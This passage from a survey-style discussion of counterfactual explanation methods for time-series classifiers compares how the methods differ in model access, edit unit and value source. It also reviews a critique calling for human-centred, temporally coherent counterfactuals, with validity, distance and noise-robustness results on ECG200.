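A detector can also be too lenient to distinguish the methods. On the solar flare data, the isolation forest showed no difference in realism between SETS and CoMTE, but the one-class support vector machine showed a large one. Even agreement between detectors would not establish that counterfactuals are realistic, since most of Multi-SpaCE's gestures in the GenFacts experiments passed the outlier test but few convinced the human evaluators.

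### Which axis explains the differences

It is tempting to read the benchmark as a test of model access or of the edit unit. The six methods differ in too many ways for that:

| Method | Access | What changes | Where new values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | labels | whole series | one recorded series |
| Native Guide | network weights | one segment | one recorded series |
| CoMTE | scores | whole channels | one recorded series |
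| SETS | labels | segments | a recorded series and mined shapelets |
| Wachter | gradients or scores | all time points | free search |
| TSEvo | scores | time points and windows | several recorded series and random draws |

No two methods in the table differ in only one column, so when Native Guide beats TSEvo on realism, the reason could be that it changes one segment, copies from a single series, or stops searching as soon as the label flips.

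Schlegel and Seidl's table lists the access and edit unit for each method, but it cannot separate their effects either. It lists CELS as a black-box method, although the original uses the classifier's gradients. For Latent-CF and Glacier, it lists access as "encoder–decoder", which describes an auxiliary network and does not specify what the method needs from the classifier.

A few experiments hold most things constant. In the cleanest test of access, Paredes Cetina and colleagues ran CONFETTI with and without class activation maps, keeping the edit unit and the source of the values the same. Without the maps, the changes were larger, but validity hardly changed. Their headline result, at least 10 percent higher confidence and 40 percent better sparsity than earlier methods, compares complete methods and does not isolate the effect of any one component.

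The best evidence on how the source of replacement values matters comes from comparing TSEvo's mutation types, which share the same model access and the same search. On CBF, copying windows from real series changed far fewer values than random draws did. The mutation types still differ slightly in edit unit, because a random draw replaces a single value and a copied window replaces several.

Glacier comes closest to a controlled test of the edit unit, since Wang and colleagues run the same gradient search on raw values or on latent codes. But a latent search also gets its new values from a decoder, so the edit unit and the source of the values change together, and their effects may be impossible to separate for latent methods. A cleaner comparison in the same paper keeps the search space fixed and varies only how strongly the loss penalizes changes in different parts of the series. Wang and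 colleagues found that the constrained versions performed well but traded some measures off against others, so changing the loss weights alone can raise a method in one ranking and lower it in another.

Details outside the three columns can matter more than anything in them. Latent-CF and LatentCF++ would have the same entry in every column, but their validity differed greatly because they used different optimisers and stopping rules.

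Other common conclusions are inferred from comparisons in which several things changed at once. One is that copying recorded values makes a counterfactual realistic. The benchmark results are consistent with this, but CELS copies every value from one of two recorded series, and a one-class support vector machine still flagged most of its counterfactuals on the CBF dataset as anomalous. Another is that latent codes improve realism, but some of the evidence comes from tests that score a decoder's output with the autoencoder it belongs to. Native Guide changes few segments because its algorithm replaces only one, so this is hardly a finding.

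CELT, from Yamaguchi and colleagues, combines latent codes with segment edits and also works for classifiers without gradients, so these properties can be combined in different ways. A better and simpler experiment could use a mask search. It would fix the neighbour, the classifier and the number of queries, then use the same algorithm to copy single points, segments or whole channels from the neighbour. Repeating the test with a decoder's output in place of the neighbour would show how the source of the values affects the results.

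### The objection that these tests ignore users and time

All of these comparisons treat a counterfactual as an edited input. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, object that people increasingly use counterfactuals as advice, which has to describe something a person can do. In one of their examples, an app for people with type 2 diabetes, a counterfactual might lower blood glucose at one time step, but eating fewer carbohydrates also affects later readings. They therefore propose changing one moment, modeling the effect on the rest of the series, and only then running the classifier.

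The usual proximity and sparsity measures penalise counterfactuals that carry a change forward to later time steps. Suppose a drop in glucose shrinks by a fifth at every time step. Lowering one reading by 10 then lowers the next three by 8, 6.4 and 5.1. Over these four steps, the coherent counterfactual changes four values and has an L1 distance of 29.5. The impossible one, which changes only the first reading, has an L1 distance of 10 and scores better on both measures.

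In formal terms, an ordinary counterfactual minimises the distance between two series. Advice should instead minimise the cost of an action:

minimise cost(x, a) over feasible actions a, subject to f(xₐ) = y′

Here xₐ is the series that would result from action a. Computing it requires a causal model of the patient or machine, which Chukwu and colleagues accept is often unavailable.

They also tested AB-CF, CoMTE, Native Guide and TSEvo on four datasets, with 100 test series from each. The classifier combined a recurrent network with a convolutional one. The results for ECG200, a set of single-channel heartbeats with two classes, show how much the direction of the change can matter:

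| Method | Valid, of 100 | Values changed, to class 1 / to class 0 | L1, to class 1 / to class 0 | DTW, to class 1 / to class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-CF | 60 | 33% / 69% | 17.3 / 38.2 | 1.31 / 1.74 |
| CoMTE | 90 | 100% / 100% | 44.0 / 40.7 | 2.92 / 2.86 |
| Native Guide | 72 | 36% / 49% | 16.9 / 19.7 | 1.75 / 1.78 |
| TSEvo | 90 | 15% / 33% | 9.5 / 20.1 | 1.80 / 2.29 |

AB-CF changed twice as much of the series when moving from one class to the other as it did in the reverse direction, a difference that a single average would hide. Chukwu and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, since people who start in one class may get worse explanations than people who start in the other.

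The validity figures need careful interpretation. CoMTE and TSEvo work very differently but had the same number of invalid results on each of the four datasets (10, 5, 3 and 0), so the most likely cause is something about those inputs. Perhaps the classifier had already mislabelled them. AB-CF and Native Guide failed on more inputs, although Native Guide had perfect validity in the benchmark by Kan and colleagues.

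Chukwu and colleagues conclude that small repairs to the existing measures are not enough, because L1 and DTW gave consistent results. But their own results are not very consistent across the two measures. For changes to class 1, TSEvo has the smallest L1 distance but only the third-smallest DTW distance, and AB-CF moves from third to first. DTW therefore adds information, although it does not account for what a patient can do.

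### The noise test

A counterfactual used as advice should also still work when someone follows it imperfectly. Chukwu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every time point of the original series and the counterfactuals, with a standard deviation ε times that of the series, and checking whether each kept its label. On ECG200, fewer than 40 percent of the counterfactuals from TSEvo and Native Guide kept the target label at ε = 0.4, while more than 65 percent of the original series kept theirs even at ε = 1.2. AB-CF's counterfactuals also lost their labels quickly as the noise increased, while CoMTE's did so gradually.

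CoMTE has an advantage on ECG200 because each series has only one channel, so replacing it returns a complete recorded heartbeat. Most other methods stop soon after the label flips. In the four-point classifier, for example, the counterfactual (0, 1.55, 1, 0) is just past the boundary, at z = 0.1. With ε = 0.4, it keeps the target label in about 56 percent of noisy copies, compared with 99 percent for the recorded neighbour (0, 2, 0, 1), at z = 2.

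Closeness to the boundary can't be the whole explanation, because if the boundary is straight and the noise is equally likely to push either way, at least half of the copies should keep their label. Class balance may account for the rest. Of the 90 inputs for which TSEvo found a valid counterfactual, 62 were in class 1 and 28 in class 0. If noise pushed every series into class 1, 69 percent of the originals and 31 percent of the counterfactuals would keep their labels, which is close to what the experiment found. The originals may therefore look more robust partly because most of them started in class 1.

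The confidence scores are even harder to interpret. Chukwu and colleagues define confidence as the probability of whichever class the model predicts. If noise returns a counterfactual to its original class and the model gives that class a high probability, the confidence score rises even though the explanation has failed.

### The reply from the method papers

*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Through Local Pattern Mining and Generative Models* (Bahri, 2026) offers the best reply to the criticism that counterfactuals are temporally incoherent. It argues that explanations which respect local patterns are more actionable and trustworthy for domain experts. Bahri, who developed SETS and DiscoX with colleagues, describes methods that replace the characteristic shapes of one class with those of another, and a neural network trained to preserve such shapes. A cardiologist, for example,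 can recognise a heartbeat shape more easily than scattered changes to single values.

This addresses the complaint about shape better than the complaint about action. A copied shape can be coherent even when the rest of the series doesn't reflect its effect. People can also recognise a pattern without knowing how to produce it. As Chukwu and colleagues point out, a patient can walk more but cannot choose the shape of an ECG.

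A simpler defence of many method papers is that they aim to explain a classifier, not to give advice. An engineer looking for faults in a model does not need a counterfactual that a patient could act on. Chukwu and colleagues accept that debugging and advice need different counterfactuals, and want each method tested for its intended use. That would mean more studies with users, like those of UniCoMTE and GenFacts, preferably with simpler explanations for comparison. Chukwu and colleagues cite research in which counterfactuals offered limited benefit over reason codes (short lists of the factors behind a decision) when users had attributes unknown to the system.
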